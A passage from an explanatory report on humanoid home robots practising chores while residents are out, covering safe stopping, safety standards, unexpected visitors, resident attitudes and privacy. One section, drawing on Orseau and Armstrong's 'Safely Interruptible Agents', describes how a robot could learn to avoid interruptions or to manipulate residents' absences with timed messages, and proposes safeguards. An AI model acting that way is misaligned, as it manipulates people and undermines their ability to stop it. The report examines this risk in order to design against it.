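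The robot can start the announcement while it is slowing down, since it doesn't need its arms for that. The announcement matters most when the person can't yet see the robot, for example when they hear crockery moving in a home they thought was empty.

How many of the six steps the robot completes depends on how much warning it gets. With the walker's 47 seconds, it can probably complete them all. With three seconds from the front door, it can slow down, speak and perhaps start lowering the plate. With no warning, it can only freeze, which is another reason to keep knives and hot pans out of practice.

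### Why cutting the power can be the wrong stop

Most industrial machines become safe when they lose power. Safety engineers call cutting the power immediately a Stop Category 0. But a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because a humanoid's safe state is standing upright, and it can stand only while its motors and balancing software keep working.

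The humanoid's emergency stop is hard to certify because it relies on balancing software, for which nobody has established a dangerous failure rate. In the conventional stop that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, two monitored switches cut the power, and their calculated rate is about 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. They tentatively compare the humanoid's stop to Category 1, in which the motors keep their power while the machine comes to rest, but they leave the classification open because it depends on whether and when the power goes off.

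A walking robot can fall if it stops too abruptly. If the stop command comes while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still. Even after it has stopped, it can fall if a sensor fails or the battery runs out. If the wait is likely to be long, the robot should therefore sit down or return to its dock.

Stopping safely is harder when the robot is handling an object. If the power fails while it is holding a pan, the robot will drop the pan if its hand springs open, and may leave it over a lit burner if its hand locks shut. Ding and colleagues note that an interruption during handling can leave the object in an uncertain state, even when the robot is standing safely. The robot has to look for the object again before it moves or reports where the object is.

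A robot can also check continuously whether it would be able to stop. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the stoppability of a state x as

V(x) = P(the robot reaches a stable pose in time, without a fall or forbidden collision, if the stop begins in x)

One method simulates stops from many moments in a task and trains a neural network to predict which will succeed. If the predicted probability of success falls below a chosen threshold, the robot stops before a safe stop becomes even less likely. In a made-up example, the predicted probability is 0.995 when the robot stands upright with a plate and 0.93 when it leans far into the lower rack. With a threshold of 0.99, the robot would have to load the rack without leaning so far.

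Sun and colleagues trained their monitor for a known task in a known environment, so a maker would need to repeat the training for each kind of practice. Their robot also ends its stop with both arms raised beside its body, which would not suit a robot holding a bowl of water. For home practice, the definition of failure would have to include dropping or spilling what the robot is carrying.

Researchers have also trained a stopping controller that doesn't depend on the task. In the simulations in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), a G1 came to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. The robot can't recover from some states, such as those in a fast run or a sharp turn, and a controlled fall may then be safer than forcing it to stay upright. A robot working slowly at a kitchen counter should rarely be in such a state,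 which is another reason to practise slowly.

### Standards and law

The main international safety standard for robots that do chores is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014). ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2020, and still listed it as current in June 2026. It covers the hazards of personal care robots, including "mobile servant robots", and has clauses on stopping, restarting, stability, speed, force and people being unaware of a robot.

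The standard applies to a robot's intended use and to conditions a maker can reasonably foresee. A resident coming home early is easy to foresee, so a maker would struggle to dismiss it as misuse. Where appropriate, the standard also covers harm to pets and property. It has no complete set of pain or injury limits for collisions, because no internationally recognised data existed when ISO published it. Makers following it also have to consider whether general safety figures, including those for how fast people approach a machine, suit children and older people.

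ISO is preparing a second edition, and a final draft was in the approval phase by June 2026. The 2024 draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has separate clauses on preventing an unwanted restart, showing the robot's status and moving it in an emergency. It excludes cleaning robots that have their own standards, so it doesn't cover much of the experience with robot vacuums. Its scope is primarily human safety and no longer mentions pets or property, which is unfortunate because pets may be at home while the robot practises.

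ISO is also writing a standard for robots that need active control to stay upright. It will deal with falling humanoids more directly than other standards, but it won't apply to humanoids in homes. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in its post *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. The committee draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

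Following a standard is one way to comply with European Union machinery law. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a standard and a member state has adopted it, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 refers to the Machinery Directive of 2006. From January 2027 the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies instead. The draft second edition has an annex that relates its clauses to the Regulation, but meeting a draft does not give a product this presumption. A company that wants to sell a practising robot in Europe in early 2027 may therefore have to prepare much of its safety case itself.

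In Ding and colleagues' factory system, a robot that has stopped stays stopped until an operator has cleared the area and confirmed that it may continue. They cite the principle of "no automatic restart" from two machinery standards. A home robot likewise shouldn't resume just because the kitchen has gone quiet or the front door has closed again. A resident has to give permission, and practice that requires an empty home also needs the full set of checks again.

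### People the robot doesn't expect

In April 2019 a house sitter in Cedar Hills, Oregon, mistook a robot vacuum for an intruder and called 911. The caller had seen shadows moving under the locked bathroom door, according to KDKA's *Deputies In Oregon Capture Roomba In Suspected Burglary*. WBUR's *Oregon Man Called Police About A Burglar* reports that three sheriff's deputies, a detective and two canine officers responded. The deputies heard rustling and ordered whoever was inside to come out, but nothing happened. They opened the door with guns drawn and found the vacuum, according to AP's *Deputies respond to home invasion, find robot vacuum cleaner* (2019).

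Nobody was hurt in the Oregon incident, and the vacuum's only malfunction was trapping itself in the bathroom. But the house sitter was allowed to be there and didn't expect a machine to be moving about. A humanoid would be more alarming, because its footsteps and shadow could be mistaken for a person's. If it stepped towards armed officers with something in its hand, they might shoot. A robot that stopped and identified itself when somebody shouted would probably have ended the incident before anyone drew a gun.

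The robot should stop for anyone, without first identifying them. Recognition takes time and can fail, and the robot could crush a stranger's fingers as easily as a resident's. The person's identity should affect only what the robot does after it stops.

A child home early from school may have no phone and may run up to the robot or grab the plate. The robot should stay still until an adult lets it continue, even if the child tells it to. A parent who gets a message that their child is home can also ring to check on them.

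A cleaner usually has a key or door code and a regular time, so the household can block practice for those hours. But cleaners sometimes swap days, and one who arrives unexpectedly needs a stop button that works without an app, and a light or label showing whether the robot might move again. A neighbour who comes in to feed the cat needs much the same. The robot shouldn't tell either of them that the family is away until six, since it can't be sure whom it is talking to.

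Firefighters may meet the robot in thick smoke, where they can't see its light or wait for it to explain itself. A smoke alarm should end practice immediately. The robot should turn off any heat sources within reach and sit down against a wall, away from the hall and the stairs. Firefighters may still have to drag the 30-kilogram robot out of the way, so it needs a place to grip and joints that don't resist.

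The robot should stop even if the person entering might be a burglar, because it can't reliably distinguish a burglar from a resident's brother with a spare key. If it blocked the door or grabbed the person, it could injure an innocent person or provoke a violent one. It can send the residents a picture, if they have agreed to that, and let them decide whether to call the police. Its announcement should avoid confirming that nobody else is home.

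### Tidying up or leaving it half done

A robot that stops partway through a task may leave the kitchen in a worse state than it found it. The dishwasher door may be open at shin height, a plate may be near the edge of the counter, and the floor may be wet. To put everything back, the robot has to move near somebody who has just walked in with shopping bags.

Whether the robot should stop immediately or finish part of its task first depends on the hazard. If it is about to lose its grip on a plate, moving the plate slowly a short distance to the counter is safer than standing still. It can leave the dishwasher open, provided that it warns the person about the door. It should put the remaining dishes away only when somebody asks it to, and at a speed suitable for working near people. Roomba's "Pause & Notify" setting already leaves a similar choice to the owner.

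A maker can reduce the problem by limiting what the robot takes out. In the earlier schedule, the robot needs five minutes to put the plates away, much longer than the walker's 47 seconds. If it takes out one plate at a time and closes each drawer before continuing, an interruption leaves much less to put away. The robot loses some practice time to the extra trips, but residents come home to a usable kitchen.

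The robot should keep its message short and start with anything that could hurt the person: "I've stopped. The dishwasher door is open, and the floor by the sink is wet. Shall I tidy up?" If something broke, the robot should say so straight away and explain where the pieces are. Success rates can go in the evening report, along with the time of the interruption and what the robot left undone.

### What a cut-off attempt should teach

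Suppose the robot makes 13 attempts with towels. Eight succeed, three fail and two end early because somebody comes home. If the software counts the two interrupted attempts as failures, the success rate is 62%, compared with 73% if it leaves them out. The schedule puts towel practice in the hours when people are most likely to return, so this error would make the robot seem worse at towels than it is, and could distort its choice of what to practise next.

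Deleting the interrupted attempts causes a different error, because long attempts are more likely to be interrupted than short ones. In an invented example, half of all attempts succeed within two minutes and the other half fail after eight. If residents interrupt 5% of the short attempts, they interrupt about 19% of the long ones at the same rate per minute. The true success rate is 50%, but it appears to be 54% if the software deletes the interrupted attempts and 47.5% if it counts them as failures.

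Deletion can distort a statistic, and it can also affect an agent's behaviour. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, quotes its researcher Stuart Armstrong as saying that deleting certain histories from the training data changes that behaviour "in unfortunate ways".

A better approach is to keep the movements up to the interruption and estimate how the attempt would have ended. If the robot was holding the plate over the slot, and attempts that reach this point succeed 80% of the time, the software credits the movements so far with 0.8 instead of 0. The estimate may be wrong, particularly early in training, but it avoids counting the attempt as a failure just because a resident came home. The software should leave the emergency stop movements out of the data, or the robot may learn to put plates on the counter halfway through loading them.

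### Whether a robot could learn to keep people away

Interruptions can also affect which situations a robot prefers. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than staying in. A robot that treats the shutdowns as part of its task learns to sort boxes indoors, although its owner would prefer it to carry boxes in.

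A home robot that is rewarded for each successful practice attempt gets no more reward once somebody comes home and practice stops, so it could learn to favour actions that tend to precede long absences. If it also chose when to message residents, it might learn that sending "the kitchen floor is still wet" at three in the afternoon leads to longer sessions, without needing to understand why people stayed out. A controller that only moves an arm for six minutes at a time has almost no way to influence when residents return. The risk comes from letting one learning system control practice, messages and the schedule over many weeks.

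Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of a feature of the world. During an interruption, an "interruption policy" replaces the robot's usual one. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, its usual policy tends towards the behaviour that would be best if nobody were to interrupt it again. Such a robot gains nothing by avoiding or seeking interruptions.

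Some common learning algorithms already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and reaching the next state s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The update uses the best next action even if a stop command forces the robot to do something else. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimates.

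If the reward r is 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the next state is worth 1 for carrying on and 0 for halting, then Q-learning's target is 0.9 whether or not somebody comes home. Sarsa's target is 0.9 if the robot carries on and 0 if it has to halt. If the robot has to halt half the time, Sarsa's estimate settles around 0.45, and the robot starts to favour states where it can carry on undisturbed. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating Sarsa with the action that its usual policy would have chosen. They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment.

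The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa rest on assumptions that a kitchen doesn't meet. The robot must be able to get from any state to any other, which is impossible once a glass breaks, and it must try every action in every state infinitely often. The designer must also have specified the right reward. The guarantee applies only in the long run, so interruptions could still distort the first month of practice. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether every algorithm can be made safely interruptible, including policy search, which adjusts a robot's behaviour directly.

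The proof requires the learner to ignore some stop commands early on so that it explores enough. In one version, it obeys with probability 1 − c / log t after t steps, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, it would still ignore about one command in seven after 1,000 steps. A home robot has to obey every time. Doing so probably won't reduce its learning much, because people come home at different moments, and the robot can practise whatever they interrupted on another day.

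The theory also offers little help with interruptions the robot can foresee. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that somebody switches off every night at two, and would like the robot to prepare for the shutdown without resisting it. They expect this may need a completely different solution. A robot that learns as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to avoid taking out a plate at 3:25, five minutes before the family is due.

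A simple solution is to have a fixed scheduler, which doesn't learn from rewards, decide when practice may start and when it must wind down, while the learning system controls only how the robot performs the skill. The learning system's reward depends on how well each attempt went, not on the number of attempts, session length or whether anybody is home. Phone and door signals go to the scheduler and the stopping software. The learning system can't message residents, lock doors or change the away mode.

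This separation can still fail, because the robot's microphones may pick up a key in the lock just before each cut-off. The learning system could then associate the sound with lost rewards even though it never receives the door signal. A maker can test for this in simulation by training several copies of the robot with interruptions and several without, then letting each choose whether to do the same practice near the front door or in a back room. If the interrupted copies choose the back room more often, they have learned to avoid people.

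## Whether residents are comfortable with it

Residents may not want a robot practising in their home even if it always stops safely. They come home to a kitchen it has been using all day, and know little about what it did beyond what it reports. Researchers have studied how people react when a robot does something nobody requested, and pollsters have asked whether people want household robots. Little of this work concerns an empty home, so it gives only indirect evidence of how residents would feel.

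### Unrequested actions

*Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions* (Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2020) reports three online studies that used videos of Kuri, a small wheeled robot with a movable head. In each video, a person at a laptop asks Kuri to check one of eight boxes. Kuri drives over, looks in, and comes back to report what is inside. In most versions, it also checks something nobody has mentioned.

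The researchers based these detours on a simple model of curiosity, in which the robot's reward is

R = R_int + R_task + R_step

R_int rewards the robot for checking a box whose contents it doesn't know, R_task rewards it for delivering the answer, and R_step is a penalty for each step. The robot goes straight to the requested box if R_task is much larger than R_int, and checks every box before answering if R_int is larger.

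Viewers rated the robot's competence from 1 to 5 on a scale that combined qualities such as efficiency, focus and responsibility.

| Study | What the robot did | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| First, 72 people | Checked only the requested box | 4.30 |
| | Then checked a nearby box | 3.67 |
| | Then checked a more distant box | 3.46 |
| | Checked a nearby box first | 3.60 |
| Second, 72 people | Checked only the requested box | 4.27 |
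| | Then checked a nearby box | 3.56 |
| | Then checked a nearby box that the person needed next | 3.79 |
| | Then checked a rubbish bin | 3.82 |
| Third, 120 people | Checked only the requested box | 4.36 |
| | Then checked a nearby box, without mentioning it | 3.42 |
| | Same, and reported what was in it | 3.53 |
| | Same, and explained that it was curious | 3.58 |
| | Same, and explained that the information might be useful | 3.76 |

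An unexplained check of a nearby box lowered the robot's score by 0.6 to 0.9 points. The distance and the order of the checks made no reliable difference. One viewer was also unsure whether the robot's answer described the requested box or the last one the robot had looked into.

The explanation about usefulness recovered 0.34 of the 0.94 points lost, and the explanation about curiosity recovered about half as much. Reporting the contents made no reliable difference. Ratings also improved when the extra box turned out to be the next one the person needed. The result for the bin is hard to interpret because only 13 of the 72 viewers mentioned it, and others may not have noticed it.

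Walker and colleagues suggest that if people can accept exploration that interrupts a task, they might accept it more readily during a robot's "downtime". They didn't test this, as every robot in their videos had a person waiting for an answer.

### What being off duty changed

Weatherwax's master's thesis, *The Case of the Curious Robot* (2021), compared a robot's curiosity on duty and off duty. Thirty people watched animations of the robot Kuri delivering post in an office. When Kuri passed a box in a corridor, it ignored the box, glanced at it, circled it with three pauses, or circled it twice with seven pauses. About half the viewers saw Kuri on its way to collect a letter, and the others saw it returning to its charger after its delivery. The corridor scene was identical in both versions.

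The table gives average ratings out of 7.

| Curiosity | Likability, on / off duty | Competence, on / off duty | Responsibility, on / off duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.82 / 6.04 | 5.88 / 5.31 | 6.35 / 5.92 |
| Low | 6.01 / 6.02 | 6.18 / 5.54 | 6.06 / 5.85 |
| Medium | 5.47 / 5.42 | 5.12 / 4.69 | 5.41 / 5.23 |
| High | 3.94 / 5.12 | 3.29 / 4.46 | 3.76 / 4.46 |

Being off duty mattered for likability and competence mainly at the highest level of curiosity. Between medium and high curiosity, likability fell by 1.5 points and competence by 1.8 for the on-duty robot, compared with only 0.3 and 0.2 for the off-duty robot.

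Viewers still liked the most curious off-duty robot less than the one that ignored the box. Ratings of responsibility and focus fell in both groups, with no statistically reliable difference between the groups. Averaged over all 30 viewers, the focus rating dropped from 6.1 to 2.4. One person called the most curious off-duty robot "Faulty and undependable", although it had no work left to do.

With about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on responsibility. The most curious version also ran for 126 seconds, compared with 56 for the medium one, so viewers of the on-duty robot may have disliked the delay as much as the curiosity. Still, the result is a concern for self-practice, because residents may like a robot that explores in its free time but not consider it responsible enough to handle their plates unsupervised.

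In a second study, Weatherwax told 64 people to expect a "curious", "learning" or "autonomous" robot and showed them the on-duty videos. Whatever the label, people rated the robot lower as a worker the more curious it was. Those expecting a learning robot thought the version that only glanced at the box matched their expectations best (3.86 out of 5) and the most curious version worst (2.48). A maker that advertises a learning robot therefore can't assume that buyers expect hours of visible trial and error.

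Both papers used videos and office scenes, although Walker and colleagues filmed theirs in a classroom. The viewers owned nothing in the scene and weren't imagining their own empty kitchen. The setting could change the result considerably. Weatherwax cites a study in which maternity ward staff welcomed a hospital delivery robot, while trauma unit staff sabotaged it and pushed it into closets.

People can also enjoy interacting with a curious robot. In *Investigating LLM-Driven Curiosity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2025), 20 people made pizzas or cocktails with a two-armed robot controlled by a large language model. They preferred the version that asked about their tastes and shook containers to find out what was inside, even though the interaction took longer. In *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann,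 Salge and colleagues, 2021), 24 people rated a small rolling robot as warmer when intrinsic motivation drove its behaviour than when it only reacted to them. People took part in the robot's exploration in both experiments, whereas residents who are out during practice see only the results.

### What the polls asked

Interest in household robots varies greatly with the question asked. In YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* (2025), 38% of 1,247 American adults were interested in a robot that helps with household tasks. Altman Solon's *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025) found that 65% of over 1,000 American consumers were interested in owning an "advanced home robot". But only 11% of the 1,000 adults in Verasight's *Buying an Optimus-like robot assistant remains unlikely* (2025) said they were likely to buy a robot like Tesla's humanoid, and 73% said they were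 unlikely to.

Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Roboter im Haushalt* cites a representative survey by the industry association Bitkom in which 48% of Germans were open to a humanoid robot in the household and 47% rejected the idea.

In 2026, Live Science's *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?* invited readers to vote. Hughes-Castleberry reports in *'Maybe robots can maintain houseplants'* that over 600 had voted by September 15. Of these, 42% would hand over their chores and 36% wouldn't trust a robot with their dishes or data. The voters were readers of a science site who chose to take part, so the percentages don't apply to the wider public.

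None of these results shows how many people would leave a robot with arms alone at home or let it practise there, but the worries people reported are more informative. YouGov found that 49% were concerned about reliability, 48% about privacy and 43% about the safety of family members. Practising in an empty home should ease the worry about family safety, but it could worsen the other two because nobody is there to notice a fault or see what the robot records. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung, more than half of the Germans surveyed also fear that humanoids would make them lose control of their home.

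A survey about shops suggests that some people prefer robots they don't have to see. Semafor's *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* reports that most Americans would be comfortable with robots in a grocery shop's stock room or loading dock, but only 39% with robots at the self-checkout. However, employees are usually around to supervise robots in a shop, and shoppers don't own the stock, whereas residents have to pay for whatever a robot breaks in their home.

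### Relief and unease

One participant in *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home* (2023) didn't want her robot vacuum running when the children were there, because they stood in its way and it bumped into them. Running it while everyone is away would avoid that problem. But she also didn't want a robot to decide for itself when to run, because she would then have to rush to clear things out of its way. She would make an exception if it sensed that the children had brought in a lot of dirt.

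Many households would be relieved not to hear the practice, which adds up to 79 attempts a day in the earlier schedule. But they would be uneasy about changes they found when they came home. A resident who finds a favourite mug on the wrong shelf doesn't know whether the robot used it, dropped it or only moved it out of the way. A new scratch on the table is worse, because the robot, the cleaner or a flatmate could have made it. If the robot has already failed to report one breakage, residents may blame it for every later one.

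Some people also dislike the idea that a robot has been looking around their home. In *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* (Radka, Layne and Cakmak), 76 people compared pictures of humanoids with pictures of robots built for a single task. They mostly preferred the single-task robots and were roughly neutral about humanoids' effect on their privacy. But one participant compared a humanoid's blank face to a security camera, and others worried about hacking and remote control.

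These ratings may be too favourable. Radka and colleagues told participants they could assume the robots were extensively tested and approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and some participants gave this as their reason for trusting the robots. Residents wouldn't have the same reassurance about a skill their robot is still practising.

### Who decides what the robot practises

Residents may mind a robot acting alone less if it is following their own instructions. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people at an American university to imagine using four versions of a robot. The participants, all aged 18 to 34 and mostly women, rated on a five-point scale how much control they would feel they had.

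The paper's statistical model uses a robot steered by the user as its baseline. It subtracts 0.865 if the robot acts autonomously and 1.996 if a third party programs or operates it, then adds back 0.980 if both are true.

| Version of the robot | Change in sense of control |
|---|---|
| User steers it | 0 |
| User teaches it, and it acts autonomously | −0.87 |
| Remote professional steers it | −2.00 |
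| It acts autonomously on the manufacturer's program | −0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 = −1.88 |

Once an outsider was involved, it hardly mattered whether the robot acted autonomously. The sample was small and the robots were imaginary, but the result suggests that residents should choose what the robot practises. "Get better at our pasta bowls" is a request from the household, even if the robot practises forty times with nobody watching. Residents are more likely to feel that they have lost control when the maker chooses the practice for its own training programme.

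Participants in Yang and colleagues' study wanted more control when the risk was higher, for example when a robot prepared a snack for a child with allergies. *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026) similarly reports that people generally trusted robots with basic jobs such as taking out the rubbish, but hesitated to give them full autonomy in more personal tasks. A household might therefore accept unwatched practice with towels long before it lets the robot practise sorting medicines or underwear.

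Residents can express such preferences through permissions for rooms and objects. Earlier sections discussed these permissions as a way to prevent accidents, but they also matter when nothing would be damaged. A robot could upset a family by folding letters or moving a dead parent's watch. It should practise only in rooms and with objects that residents have explicitly approved. Residents could set aside a box of old plates and towels for practice, so that they don't have to think of everything the robot mustn't touch.

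### Activity logs and replay

Residents coming home could use a good log to check when the robot practised, in which rooms and with which objects, what it broke, and whether it put everything back. The log would also give the reason for each session. The results from Walker and colleagues suggest that it should explain how the practice will help, for example "I practised with plates because you ask me to load them most evenings". The reason given has to be the real one. Even this kind of explanation recovered only about a third of the lost competence rating.

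Photographs of each worktop before and after practice would show what had moved. Residents could check them in a few seconds and would not have to rely on the robot's report that it has tidied up, which may be wrong if its vision system makes a mistake.

Video replay gives residents more to check, but few will watch six hours of towel folding. If the software relies on its success checker to pick clips, it will leave out the failures that the checker missed, so it should also include some clips at random. Suppose that in 2% of attempts the robot scrapes a plate without noticing. A resident who watches ten random clips has an 18% chance of seeing at least one scrape (1 − 0.98¹⁰). After 50 clips over a working week, the chance is 64%.

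Replay also creates new recordings from inside the home. A simplified animation of the robot's joints and the objects it handled would show how it loaded a plate without showing the photographs on the fridge. But the animation would also leave out anything the robot failed to detect, including some damage that residents want to find. The robot could store the original video locally for a week so that residents can investigate a breakage, then delete it unless they choose to save it.

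### Flatmates, children and guests

The person who buys the robot can't consent for everyone. *Towards Natural Language Environment* calls for data collection to be fully transparent and governed by users' consent, but in a shared home many of the people affected never open the robot's app.

Each resident has at least three separate decisions to make: whether to let the system use their phone to detect absence, whether to let the robot into their room, and whether to let the maker train its models on recordings that show their belongings. A resident may agree to some of these and refuse others. When the owner taps a single "I agree" button on their own phone, the other residents haven't consented to any of them.

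A flatmate who says no shouldn't have to give up their privacy because the others complain that the robot never practises. They could press a button by the door when they leave instead of sharing their location, or agree to practice only on certain days. Anyone should be able to withdraw permission without explaining why.

Logs can reveal residents' activities to one another. If the log shows that the robot cancelled Tuesday's session because somebody was at home at eleven, a parent may learn that a teenager skipped school, or a jealous partner that somebody had a visitor. The household needs to know that the robot didn't practise, but it seldom needs to know whose presence prevented it. An ordinary log entry could read "conditions not met", and the detailed evidence could stay locked on the robot unless somebody needs it to investigate an accident.

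Parents usually decide for young children, but even a small child can say that the robot mustn't touch a particular toy. Guests are harder to include because they may not know that the robot exists. A host can tell them about it and pause practice during the visit, which also prevents the robot from starting because it wrongly detects that nobody is home. A notice by the door would help cleaners and neighbours who come in while the residents are away.

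The search for people before practice is especially intrusive because the robot may have to point a camera at beds and into bathrooms, and anyone it finds, such as a sleeping guest, may not know they are being filmed. The robot should therefore process the images immediately and keep only a record of whether each room appeared empty, appeared occupied or was not checked.

### A record of when nobody is home

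Practising only when residents are away creates a sensitive record, even if the camera never records a person. The robot has to detect when each absence begins and ends, so its log shows when the home was empty.

The forecast is more dangerous than the diary because a burglar can use it in advance. In the earlier example, anyone who obtains the scheduler's output learns that there is a 97% chance that nobody will come home between 12:30 and 2:00.

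Someone who notices that the robot is active can sometimes infer from that alone that the home is empty. Suppose a home is empty for 40% of the working day. A vacuum on a fixed timetable runs whether or not anyone is in, so an observer who notices it running still puts the chance of an empty home at 40%. If a robot practises only when the estimated chance that somebody is in is below 0.5%, and that estimate is sound, an observer who notices it practising can put the chance of an empty home above 99.5%. A neighbour could notice by hearing plates clatter through the wall.

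An eavesdropper on the network may be able to tell what a home robot is doing without breaking any encryption. In *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments* (2024), Ulsmåg, Lin and Lee recorded the internet traffic of a popular robot vacuum during selected cleaning events. The contents of the messages were encrypted, but the information in their headers was enough to identify certain events. The study covered only one vacuum, and an eavesdropper would first need access to the traffic. But a robot that sends video only while it practises would probably produce an even more recognisable pattern.

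Delaying the upload until three in the morning would hide when practice took place, but a larger file would still indicate a longer absence. The robot could hide this too by padding every night's upload to the same size with random data. It could also practise gentle tasks while people are at home, so that activity would no longer mean the home was empty.

### What leaks and hacks have shown

Images from a home robot can leak without anyone hacking it. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported in *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet* that workers in Venezuela had posted pictures taken inside people's homes to private online groups. Development versions of the Roomba J7 had taken the pictures in 2020, and iRobot had sent them to Scale AI, which hires workers to label images for training AI.

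iRobot said that the robots had modifications never present in the ones it sold, and that the people using them had signed agreements to send it video. It had left them to remove anything sensitive from the robots' path, including children. The incident therefore doesn't show that ordinary Roombas leaked pictures. It shows how little control a person has over a recording once it passes through several companies, even after signing an agreement. A practising robot could need many more labels, because remote workers may have to judge whether its attempts succeeded.

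Attackers have also taken over vacuums in customers' homes. Australia's ABC News reported in October 2024 that somebody had hacked Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several American cities that May. The attacker could see inside the homes, steered the vacuums and shouted abuse through their speakers. Ecovacs attributed the takeovers to passwords that customers had also used elsewhere. Someone with the same access to a robot like NEO would also be able to control its arms.

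A single mistake on a company's servers can expose far more homes. In February 2026, The Verge reported that Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer his own DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller when he found that he could access about 7,000 others in 24 countries, including camera images and floor plans. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. The owners could not have prevented the exposure, even with strong passwords.

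No single precaution would have prevented all of these cases, because they involve different weaknesses. Better passwords wouldn't have stopped the labelling workers from sharing pictures, for example, and DJI's servers would still have been flawed under stricter contracts. The safest approach is for the robot not to record at all, or to keep its recordings on the device.

### Processing in the home or in the cloud

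Absence data is small enough to store easily in the home. If the system records whether anybody was in during each quarter of an hour, as PreHeat did, it needs 96 bits a day, or about 4.4 kilobytes a year. Almost any home device can also run the calculations in the earlier survival table.

Recognising people in camera images takes a lot of computing, but a robot needs to do it on board so that it can still stop for people when its internet connection fails. Learning from practice is harder to keep on the robot. It may be able to update a few settings for a familiar skill itself, but retraining a large neural network may require the maker's computers.

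| Data | Where to process it | What residents give up |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and door signals | In the home | Remote access, unless they allow it |
| Past absences and forecasts | In the home | Automatic backup |
| Images from the search for people | On the robot, then delete | Pictures to check after a mistake |
| Settings for a familiar skill | On the robot where possible | Some benefit from other homes' experience |
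| Video for retraining a large model | In the cloud, with separate consent | Control over the copies |
| Accident reports | On the robot until a resident sends them | Faster diagnosis by the maker |

With local processing, the maker sees fewer failures, so it may take longer to find a fault that affects thousands of robots. It also can't easily pool the long runs of safe attempts that earlier sections recommended before unwatched practice with plates. Households could share a count of attempts and rescues, without video or times of day. Someone could still use a daily total to estimate how long the home had been empty, so the robot should send the count monthly and include practice done while people were at home.

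Keeping data on the robot doesn't protect it if somebody steals or hacks the machine. Encrypting the data and storing less of it both help against theft. The scheduler needs to know how long past absences lasted and roughly when they began, but not their exact dates, so it could add each absence to a weekly summary and delete the original entry. The summary would still show a burglar whether the home is usually empty on Tuesday mornings, but it wouldn't reveal where a teenager was on a particular Tuesday.

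Residents also need a way to erase everything without asking the maker, particularly before they sell the robot. When one flatmate moves out, the others should clear the absence history, because it would reveal the former flatmate's habits and forecasts based on it would no longer fit the household.
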